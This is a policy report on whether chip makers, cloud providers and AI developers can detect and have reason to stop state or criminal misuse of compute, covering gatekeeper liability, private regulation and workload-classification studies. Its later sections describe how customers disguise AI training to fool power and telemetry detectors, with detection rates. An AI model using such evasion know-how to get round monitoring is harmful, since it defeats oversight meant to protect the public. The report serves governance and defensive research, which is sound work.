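# Whether AI companies have the information and incentives to monitor national-scale misuse of compute

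## What a company would have to know to spot misuse by a state or a large criminal group

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and a fairly small number of companies design the chips, run the data centres and build the leading AI models. Governments and researchers therefore often expect these companies to notice when a state or a large criminal group uses their products for mass surveillance, espionage, weapons work or organised crime. People disagree about whether the companies can do so and whether they would want to.

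Sceptics who say that private companies cannot replace government in spotting such misuse usually make three claims at once. They say companies lack the information to recognise it, lack enough trained staff with enough time to look for it, and lack the motive, because looking costs money and finding something may lose them a customer. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each problem has a different remedy. A government can share information and a company can hire investigators, but a missing motive calls for something like a legal duty or the threat of a lawsuit.

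In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wrote that company laboratories have little incentive to build and test the most dangerous AI models an enemy might make. They added that this work would probably not be profitable, and that companies lack the threat intelligence and classified information that governments may hold. Monitoring one's own customers is a different task. A company needs no classified information to read its own billing records, and Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge that a firm hosting a model could in theory monitor attempts to retrain it for harm.

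CNAS (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, offers evidence against the sceptics on capacity. It says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up. But that is mostly expertise in building models, and recognising a foreign intelligence unit at work takes other skills. On motive, CNAS (2026) gives the sceptics some support. It recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable for AI misuse, so that the losses do not become "national security externalities", which fall on the public instead of on the firms in the market.

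### Who sees what along the supply chain

A chip passes through several companies before anyone runs a model on it. The chip maker, usually the American company Nvidia, sells to computer manufacturers, which build the chips into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited this chain to explain why the company finds its products hard to track, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Huang also told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

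A chip maker normally knows its direct buyer and the first destination. According to *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the seller of a physical chip has some control over where it first goes, limited control over who ends up using it, and none over what they use it for. Nvidia has been trying to learn more about where its chips are after they are sold. TechInformed described Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, although Nvidia planned to make it optional and the customer would have to install it. By December 2026 the company was going to require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Knowing a chip's location helps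 to catch smuggling but doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

Resellers and server makers know the name their buyer gave, the price and the delivery address. They usually don't know what happens to the machine after delivery, and a buyer who plans to pass it on has a strong incentive to claim an innocent purpose.

A compute provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power, is better placed to spot misuse because the machines stay in its building throughout the contract. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, from which they can probably infer the broad type of job. They cannot check details, such as what data a customer is training on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The industry says it knows even less. CCIA's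 *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade associations sent to the US government about a proposed reporting rule, said that cloud companies do not readily have information on their customers' AI training practices. The US-China Business Council, another trade body, said that customers would not store sensitive data with a provider that could look at it.

Both groups were arguing against new duties, so they had an interest in saying that providers can see little. But Heim and colleagues, who wanted providers to take on more duties, also put the limit of what providers see at the customer's code and data. That limit is partly a commercial choice, because customers pay for providers' promise not to look.

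An AI developer that runs its own model as an online service sees the most, since every request and every answer passes through its computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four large services, run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four measure how much text goes in and out with each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. How long they keep the content varies. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep no content at all. Google's standard period was 90 days. An investigator who first suspects a year-long operation in its eleventh month may therefore find that most of the conversations have been deleted.

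A developer's model often reaches the end customer through another company. For example, a software firm might build a product on the model and sell that product to police forces. The developer then sees the software firm's account and the text of the requests, but perhaps nothing that identifies the police force. Normally only the end customer knows the whole purpose of the requests.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, rents out compute and develops models, so how much it can see of a customer's activity depends on what that customer bought.

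### What counts as national-scale misuse

National-scale misuse means harmful use that a state or a comparably large group runs, or that reaches a large part of a population. It includes a state security service reading the messages of forty dissidents, even though it targets few people, as well as a fraud ring that phones every pensioner in a country.

In this definition, "national-scale" refers to the size of the actor or the harm, and the computing job behind it may be small. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ calculations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. AlphaFold 2 is not a weapon, but the paper uses it to show that controls on compute suit dangers from a few very large models and work poorly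 for small, specialised ones. A provider that looks only at its biggest customers could therefore miss a national-scale operation.

Misusers differ in what they hide. A government may be an open, paying customer, with a signed contract and a published tender. The AI company then knows who the customer is, and the dispute is about what the customer does with the service. Other state-linked users hide their identity, such as a hacking unit working behind a front company. An AI company that learned who such a user was would often need little more to act on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes know-your-customer checks for large buyers of compute, modelled on those of banks. The checks would cover who ultimately owns the customer, who its key people are, and what it says it wants the compute for. People set up front companies to give false answers to these questions.

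Criminal groups also hide, usually with fewer resources than an intelligence service. Their conduct tends to be easier to judge, because fraud and extortion are crimes almost everywhere and no government will defend them as policy. But some hackers work both for a state and for themselves, and a company may ban an account without ever learning whether its user was acting for a state.

### The four things a monitor has to establish

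To catch a state or a large criminal group misusing its services, a company has to establish who the user is, what the user is doing, whether that is harmful or unlawful, and what action would stop it. Most monitoring proposals concentrate on identity and activity because those leave records.

Suppose the interior ministry of a country of 50 million people buys cloud computing and access to an AI model to analyse phone records. The records show which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what was said. The ministry signs in its own name, so the companies know who the user is. They also know what the user is doing, because the contract describes the task and the logs match the description. The ministry loads the records, starts from a list of numbers, finds everyone connected to them, and has the model summarise each person's contacts. If each person makes ten calls a day and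 each record takes 100 bytes, the whole country produces 50 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary laptop, so the size of the job would not draw attention.

The starting list might hold the numbers of a kidnapping gang or of everyone whose phone was near an opposition rally, and the software does the same work in both cases. If each person has 100 contacts, a search two steps out from a single number covers up to 10,000 people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. To tell the two contracts apart, the company would need to know whose numbers are on the list, whether a judge approved the search, and what happens afterwards to the people it identifies. The ministry, the courts and the prisons hold that information, and if the company asks for it, the ministry can lie or cite state secrecy.

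Automated filters do not get around this. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a privacy-preserving system that would keep and inspect a customer's logs only when a high-precision test indicates a particular kind of misuse. That could work where the content itself gives the misuse away, as a request for help with writing ransomware might. A list of phone numbers contains no such sign. (Real surveillance customers are sometimes less discreet, as AI developers' threat reports show.)

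Even with all the facts, the company would still have to choose which standard to apply: local law, the law of its home country, international human rights law, or its own terms of service. If the country's law makes attending the rally an offence, the contract may be lawful there and still help the police persecute people. The point Zelikow and colleagues make about intelligence does partly apply here, since a foreign government may well know what this ministry does to its prisoners, but that government may also regard the ministry as an ally and keep quiet.

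Once a provider spots misuse, it can cut off the customer's account, which *Governing Through the Cloud* rates as highly feasible and providers do routinely. It cannot currently block one particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. Cutting off an account is less effective if the customer has good alternatives, and the ministry's 50 gigabytes would be easy to move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work across several others, or across jurisdictions.

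The chip maker has even less control after the sale. Nvidia's *No backdoors no kill switches no spyware* opposes giving Nvidia or anyone else a remote off switch, arguing that it would create a single point of failure that an attacker could exploit. Nvidia has commercial reasons to say this because it sells chips worldwide, but the security problem is real, since anyone who stole access to the switch could use it too.

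Ansari's survey rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but the survey rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself, since whoever operates the service can tamper with the evidence. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings for technical readiness and agreed exactly on five, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single score.

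### Models that run on the customer's own machines

An AI developer can observe how its model is used only when requests reach a computer that it controls. The models that run elsewhere are most often open-weight models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a large file. Anyone with the file, some standard software and enough chips can run the model without sending anything back to the developer, who may learn how many people downloaded the file and little else.

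*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why safeguards cannot be relied on to prevent misuse once people can download a model's weights. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so a user who holds the weights can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it, and people have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled in this way. The developer also cannot recall the model. When an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o proved faulty in April 2025, the company returned users to the earlier version. It cannot do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

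Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI together with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The framework acknowledges that after release a developer can no longer monitor how people use a model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It adds that the largest open-weight models need so much compute and skill to run that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That offers some reassurance about most kinds of misuse, but very little about misuse by states and large criminal groups, which have those resources.

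A developer also cannot see how its closed model is used if it installs the model in a customer's own data centre on a network with no outside connection, as an intelligence agency might demand. The developer still knows who the customer is, has a contract that limits what the customer may do, and can refuse to supply the next version. But it has to trust the customer to keep to the contract unless it has negotiated a right to inspect.

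Other companies in the chain may still have useful information. If a group runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the compute provider has billing records and can observe the hardware. If a state owns its chips, the only other companies involved are the ones that sold them, and they mostly don't know what happens after delivery. Such a state gives up the newest technology by using open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues, but a year-old model would be good enough to sort phone records.

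## Theory: what makes a private company watch its customers

A company that can recognise misuse still needs a reason to look for it. Legal scholars and economists studied this problem long before AI, mostly in finance, where a fraudster often needs an accountant or a lawyer to carry out the fraud. They call such a helper a gatekeeper, a private party that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to serve the wrongdoer. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise gatekeepers who fail to refuse, given that somebody else commits the wrong and usually takes most of the profit.

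### When the law should turn a company into a gatekeeper

Kraakman's answer has four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, took up for internet companies:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose do not deter it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to block it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
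- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, for example honest clients who become less frank with an accountant who might report them.

In Kraakman's framework, a company's lack of motive to monitor its customers is part of the case for a legal duty, because a company with enough reason to monitor would not need one. So the sceptics' claim that AI companies lack this motive counts against voluntary monitoring, but compulsory monitoring may still make sense if the framework's other conditions hold.

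Whether penalties deter misuse depends on who the misuser is, and this is equally true for customers of compute providers and of AI developers. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) says that criminals who exploit personal data from abroad are hard to prosecute because they hide their identity, the authorities where they live may not cooperate, and there may be no extradition treaty. Hu expects direct penalties to work better against an established organisation, which has a reputation and assets to lose and employees who might report it. A foreign intelligence service also has employees, but courts in one country can rarely punish another country's spies. In a country with independent courts, however, a judge can order a police force to stop the misuse.

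Compute providers and AI developers look weakest at reliably preventing misuse. Kraakman wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can avoid honest gatekeepers by dealing with someone else. If a compute provider closes an account, the customer can rent machines elsewhere, and a state can buy its own chips. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on responding to AI incidents, only the developer can restrict particular features of a model, though the compute provider hosting it may be able to take it out of use altogether. But a user banned by one developer can still go to a rival or download an open-weight model.

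Something similar happened with file-sharing after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, whose software people used to copy music and films without permission. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution of such software because the newest programs often had no central website or service to shut down. Open-weight models also lack a central point that could be shut down.

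A dominant supplier would have more power to deter misuse. Wan argues in *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability for Copyright Infringement* that a monopolist in an essential service, such as electronic payments, can deter offenders by threatening to exclude them, even if it has no control over what they do. No company has a monopoly on AI models or compute, but a few have the best models, so a ban still hurts a misuser as long as the alternatives are clearly worse for the job.

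Compute providers and developers differ in how easily they can detect misuse. Zittrain recounts three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A bouncer turns people away on some simple test, a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to watch and influence its behaviour over time. A compute provider is well suited to being a bouncer, since it can easily check customers' names, owners and payment details but usually can't see what they are computing. A developer holds the text of its users' conversations, so it could probably act as chaperone for a few large government contracts. Doing so for millions of users would be much harder. Zittrain doubted that even the operator of an online bulletin board could be a chaperone, because it would have to know everything that passed through its system and judge whether it was true, and a large AI developer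 has the same problem.

Either company could report a customer's misuse of compute if it had someone to report it to. *Deployment Corrections* proposes a "phone line" between law enforcement and compute providers, but this would be of little use if the customer being reported were the police.

### The company's sums

The incentive to monitor comes down to a comparison of costs. Let H be the harm that monitoring would prevent. Most of it falls on other people, but the company bears some share of it, s, for instance through sales lost after a scandal. Let P be the legal penalty that the company avoids by monitoring, multiplied by the chance that it would have had to pay. On the other side are the cost of monitoring, C, and the profit on lost business, B, which includes misusers whom the company bans and honest customers who leave because they dislike being watched. A company that cares only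 about profit monitors when

sH + P > C + B.

Monitoring is worth doing for society when H > C + B. The company's incentive to monitor is smaller than society's by the part of H that the company does not bear, either through its own losses or through payments the law requires.

In a hypothetical example, monitoring costs a company $10m a year, loses it $3m of business and prevents $100m of harm, and the law imposes no penalty. If the company bears 5% of the harm, monitoring saves it $5m but costs it $13m, a net loss of $8m. It breaks even only if it bears 13% of the harm. Below that share, a company that considers only its own accounts won't monitor, even though society would avoid $100m of harm for $13m.

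A legal penalty could make up the missing $8m. If the authorities discover one in ten failures to monitor, the fine has to be more than $80m.

A company's incentive to monitor also depends on the form of the penalty. If it has to pay for all misuse however careful it was, monitoring can produce evidence against it, so it may prefer not to look. Kraakman's 1998 survey presents a negligence rule as the natural remedy, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable steps to monitor. But a company that monitors reasonably then has no legal reason to do more, such as redesigning the product to make misuse harder.

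Full liability can also make a company too cautious, as the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani argued about online gatekeepers in an article that Zittrain cites. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a customer brings the company $100 in profit, gains $10,000 from the service, and poses a small risk of misuse, with an expected harm of $500. A company liable for all harm will drop this customer, leaving society $9,600 worse off.

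Poor information weakens the incentive too. If the company's filters and investigators catch only half the misuse, the harm prevented falls to $50m and the break-even share doubles to 26%.

So far we have assumed that banned users give up. If 60% of them instead move to a rival and do the same harm there, monitoring prevents $40m of harm rather than $100m. That is still well above the $13m it costs, so society should want it. The effect on the company's own incentive depends on which harm it bears. If its losses come from scandals and lawsuits over its own service, the harm that moved to a rival no longer costs it anything, and its break-even share stays at 13%. If it suffers from the harm wherever that happens, as it would from a wave of fraud against its own staff, the break-even share rises to 32.5%.

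| Share of the harm that the company bears | Result of monitoring if it bears only harm done through its own service | Result of monitoring if it bears harm done through any service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | loses $8m | loses $11m |
| 13% | breaks even | loses $7.8m |
| 32.5% | gains $19.5m | breaks even |

A company can therefore have good reason to drive misusers away even when this does society little good. If 90% of them moved to a rival, monitoring would prevent only $10m of harm, less than it costs. But a company that bore 20% of the harm done through its own service would still make a net gain of $7m.

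Rivals' behaviour also affects how much any one company's monitoring achieves. Hu makes a related point about personal data, arguing that even a careful person has little reason to protect data that many careless people also hold. Similarly, a company has less reason to ban users if it expects its rivals to take them. If all the rivals monitor, banned users have fewer places to go and the harm prevented rises back towards $100m. This is the main economic argument for a rule that binds every provider instead of leaving each to set its own. Such a rule would be most effective against ordinary criminals, because a state with its own chips and a downloaded model doesn't need any of the providers bound by the rule.

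### Motives other than a legal penalty

Companies monitor customers even without a specific legal duty, so they must sometimes bear enough of the harm from misuse to make monitoring worthwhile. Several motives can increase their share, and each covers a different part of the problem.

Reputation is the motive that companies cite most readily. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) expects leading AI firms to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to other companies, particularly in regulated industries. A bank, for example, will hesitate to buy from a developer whose model criminals recently used to steal from other banks. Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to watch for misuse that journalists or researchers can discover and that its customers dislike. It gives much less reason to watch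 for secret surveillance in a country where the company has few other customers.

Stephen Choi's *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* (1998) argues that contracts alone should in many situations give certifiers, firms that vouch for the quality of what others sell, enough incentive to screen accurately, although markets can fail. Buyers want to know which products are good, so a certifier can profit from a record of accuracy. When an AI company's customer conducts surveillance, however, the people who would gain from better screening are the targets, who buy nothing from the company and may not know that it is involved.

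Liability covers harm to people who can find out what happened to them and sue in a court with jurisdiction over the company. A pensioner who lost money to AI-assisted fraud might be able to do both, but a dissident in a foreign prison has much less chance. Even in the fraud case, *Deployment Corrections* notes that tracing an incident to the compute provider that hosted the model takes forensic work.

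Pressure from staff is most useful against open customers in military work, policing and surveillance, whom reputation and lawsuits often fail to reach. Engineers can protest or resign over a government contract they know about, and specialists who are hard to replace have some bargaining power. Staff pressure can't help with a front company that no employee has noticed. It also depends on what employees believe, and they may well approve of a contract that outsiders consider abusive.

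Companies also act early to avoid new laws. *Who Do You Sue?*, an essay on how states and platforms together control online speech, quotes Facebook's global head of policy as saying that companies are "eager to predict regulation" so that they can adjust their policies in time. This motive leads companies to watch for whatever worries legislators in their main markets, which will more often be fraud at home than surveillance abroad. The essay also notes that when platforms restrict users before any law requires it, the users have no law to challenge in court. Fear of regulation could also make a company ignore misuse of its product by the government that would regulate it.

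The last and simplest motive is that the company is sometimes itself the victim, as when people rent its machines with stolen cards or break into its systems, or when rivals copy its models. It then bears nearly all of the harm, so s is close to 100% and the company wants roughly the monitoring that society would want. The investigators it hires may also come across state-backed hackers, who use some of the same tricks to hide. But this motive doesn't apply to a ministry that pays its invoices on time, because the ministry does the company no harm.

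### Competing private regulators

Supporters of private governance begin with the weakness of government agencies. Ball's main example is the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have frequently supported the controls, but as of April 2025 the bureau still lacked the money to enforce them properly and was using outdated computer systems. Ball doubts that a new AI regulator would be treated better. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, add that public agencies are poorly placed to invent monitoring technology, because engineers on the public payroll lack the incentives and support that a private firm could give them. (Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.)

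Hadfield and Clark also object to leaving the matter to industry. They argue that AI standards involve choices about values and that the engineers who sit on standards committees answer mainly to the companies that employ them. Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation, in which a government would require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. The government would license the regulators, set the results they had to achieve, audit them, and suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency. If the audits worked, no regulator could win customers by offering to achieve less than the government required.

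In one example, a private regulator of banks automatically samples the banks' transactions. The government then checks a random selection of that regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through. In another, an expert group licenses testing companies based on whether their tests justify high confidence that a model would not help anyone outside government make biological weapons, a standard that does not cover states.

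The scheme has two advantages for monitoring customers. Every AI company in the country would have to take part, so a banned user would have fewer places to go. And a regulator that served several companies could build detection tools once and spread the cost among them. But success would be hard to measure, because a successful intelligence operation, unlike a car accident, leaves nothing for an auditor to count. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could test a regulator of drones by trying to break into the drones' software. A government could similarly send in investigators who pose as misusers, though this would only show how well a regulator catches the tricks the investigators thought of.

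Ball borrows from Hadfield and Clark but makes the system voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI developers and audit the developers once a year. A developer that joined and passed its audit would receive a safe harbour, meaning nobody could sue it in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for harm its customers did by misusing its models. Developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. If the commission revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would also lose the protection, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

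Suppose, using the invented figures above, that certification requires the full $13m monitoring programme and that the programme saves the company $5m. The company will join if it expects lawsuits over customer misuse to cost it more than $8m. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, the safe harbour is worth little and few companies will join. The incentive Ball proposes therefore depends on a threat of lawsuits that Ball thinks is bad for the industry.

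Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball argues that AI will be just as basic to the economy and open to an even wider range of misuse. The comparison is fair for a compute provider that rents out machines, but less convincing for a developer whose model wrote the fraudster's script. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

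A narrower problem is the scheme's scope. Ball wants the commission to focus on physical injury and lost or damaged property, and to ignore other harms unless lawmakers add matching legal protections. A private body could demand monitoring for illicit requests, because it is on Ball's list of things that AI governance should encourage. The scheme would cover an attack that shut down a hospital, but probably not the secret tracking of a journalist. Companies' other motives don't lead them to look for that kind of misuse either.

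Companies can receive lenient treatment for wrongdoing because they hired outside experts. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira argue that enforcers should give this credit only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent about their work. By the same reasoning, a certificate should protect a developer only if the certifier has something to lose. Ball's certifiers could lose their licences, but fewer cases would reach court, and lawsuits are one way the public learns what a company knew.

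### The dependence on public law

Both proposals would be much weaker without a statute, because no company would have to buy the regulation that Hadfield and Clark describe, and Ball's private bodies would have no legal protection to offer. Ball accepts this, calling the government commission "the source of all authority" that the private bodies have. Critics can fairly say that neither plan shows private governance replacing government.

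Supporters of company monitoring can reply that a government can supply the motive, through a duty or a penalty, while companies supply information and technology that the government lacks. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators in other industries already make large firms police the businesses they deal with. The firms must write a right to inspect into their contracts, and must pressure or punish anyone they find breaking the rules. Cloud contracts could include a similar right. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could add rules on AI use to their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, or act on intelligence from the police. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system would give private firms broad, unaccountable power.

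This division of labour makes sense for fraud rings and foreign hackers, where the government wants the company to succeed. It works badly when the government that would have to write the rule is the one misusing compute. Hadfield and Clark let each country choose its own goals and license the regulators it trusts. They count this as an advantage because the United States and China would not have to agree on a standard. But a country whose interior ministry tracks protesters would also decide how closely anyone monitors that ministry.

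The AI company's home government could require it to monitor foreign governments as well. That would give the company a motive that the customer's own law never will. A company that sells worldwide might also find it simplest to apply one set of checks everywhere. The rule's effect would then depend largely on whether the home government is willing to enforce it when the customer is an ally.

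## Technical studies: what a cloud provider can tell from a customer's computing use

Even if a law gives compute providers a reason to watch their customers, they can report only what they are able to find out. In 2024 Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers to work out what providers can learn without reading customers' files. A provider can probably tell from its ordinary records how much compute a customer uses and the broad type of job, or workload, the customer runs, such as training a model or answering queries with one.

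These studies aimed to support rules on very large training runs, for which a regulator needs to know little more than the type and amount of computing. Finding a secret police force or a fraud ring among the customers is harder, and the provider has to try to do it with the same records.

### The records a provider already keeps

Providers hold customers' names, billing addresses, bank or card details, and the internet addresses they log in from. Customers can fake much of this. Providers also have billing records that show how many chips each customer rented, what kind, and for how long. These records are very hard for customers to fake because the provider allocates the machines itself.

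Providers also measure power use and the traffic between servers, mainly to keep the service running well. Some record how busy each machine's processors and memory are. A customer can change these readings by changing how the job runs, but this usually makes the job less efficient.

Providers normally don't keep or inspect a customer's code and data. Their terms of service let them look only with permission, to keep the system working, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues found that without access to the code and data, a provider can't even establish which model a customer is running or whether that model passed a particular safety test. A provider might therefore see that a ministry runs some model around the clock without knowing whether the ministry uses it to read tax returns or private letters.

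### How a provider infers the type of job

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from outside signals, without reading its content. The most obvious signal is the customer's order. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by very fast network links probably intends to train a large model. The provider can then tell from the hours billed whether the customer had time to finish training.

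Power use gives more detail. During training, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together, then exchange results before starting the next. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Power use has no such regular cycle when a model answers queries, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them.

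Network traffic also differs between training a model and running a public chatbot. Training needs heavy traffic between servers, in patterns that depend on how the developer divides the work, but little traffic with the internet. A public chatbot exchanges data over the internet all day.

Processors tend to stay evenly busy when training a model, while their load usually varies with demand when the model is answering queries. Providers find these patterns harder to measure on "bare-metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software.

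Chips can also count calculations by numerical precision. AI jobs commonly use less precise numbers than scientific simulations do, so the counts help distinguish a language model from a climate model. Providers rarely watch individual customers this closely, and Heim and colleagues say providers would have to explain this monitoring clearly in their terms of service. The most direct evidence of training would be changes to a model's weights in the chip's memory, but providers cannot currently observe those changes.

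In practice, a provider would combine several signals. Heim and colleagues suggest that it collect labelled examples of different jobs on its own hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then ask large customers to declare what they are running, and investigate if the declaration doesn't match the classification or the classification is uncertain.

### How accurate the inference is

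In a promising early result cited by Heim and colleagues, a classifier trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They write that a commercial provider might do worse because its customers are more varied than the researchers in this field, who mostly ran the jobs themselves, with fairly standard software and on few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

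Ansari's April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated billing records as ready to use. It also rated workload classification as ready to use with cooperative customers, but said the method needed more engineering for uncooperative ones because nobody had systematically tested its accuracy against deliberate disguise. Know-your-customer checks also needed a few more years, mainly because providers did not coordinate. Power monitoring could spot large computing sites, but no published study had measured how often it would mistake other work for AI training.

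Three teams have since filled part of that gap. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to some of the most powerful data-centre chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a whole data centre.

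All three teams also tried to fool their own detectors.

| Study | Ordinary jobs | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, 98% or more after the team added a special rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | at least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% detected over a day for the best disguise, with 0.1% false alarms |

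The low figures are close to worst cases. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the disguise's designer had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the detector. The detector was right 95.2% of the time on average against other disguises it had not seen before. Once the researchers had trained it on examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp likewise found that an unfamiliar disguise caused more trouble than an unfamiliar model. A provider would therefore have to keep updating its detector, much as antivirus companies do, and would be most vulnerable to an opponent skilled enough to invent a new disguise.

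Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale training runs by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The added expense would deter most companies, but an intelligence service that has a large budget and wants a modest model might accept it.

False alarms are a problem even with honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled 3.06% of recordings of other work as training. Kimpson and colleagues' rate was lower, at 1%, but a day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site that did no large-scale training would still set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's observations lowers the rate. Their method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

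A cloud provider controls the machines it rents out, so it can mostly trust its own readings. An inspector in a data centre that a state runs for itself can't trust what the chips' software reports, so Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an outside probe.

This explains why studies of arms-control agreements are more pessimistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying jobs from signals such as power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expected states to be able to get around technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress on them. The 2026 tests are part of that progress, but none took place in a commercial data centre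 with real customers, and the largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight chips. It is still unknown how well a provider would do against an uncooperative customer using thousands of chips.

A more basic problem is that these detectors were built to detect whether a customer is training a model, while surveillance, fraud and espionage mostly involve running a model that is already trained. Even a perfect detector would put a secret police force's message-reading system in the same category as a shop's customer-service chatbot.

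### Adding up the compute

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer has used. In its simplest form it needs only the bill and the chip's specifications:

total operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

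Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the chips perform 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This customer could have trained a model using about three times that amount.

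The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period exactly and can look up the chips' peak speed, but it has to estimate utilisation. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation and 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 100%, which is unattainable. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with measurements from the machines, such as how busy the processors were. The total is still only an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have trained ten small models instead of one large one. This accounting is better at ruling out a training run above the threshold than at confirming one, because a customer who has never rented enough chips to reach the threshold can't have crossed it on that provider's machines.

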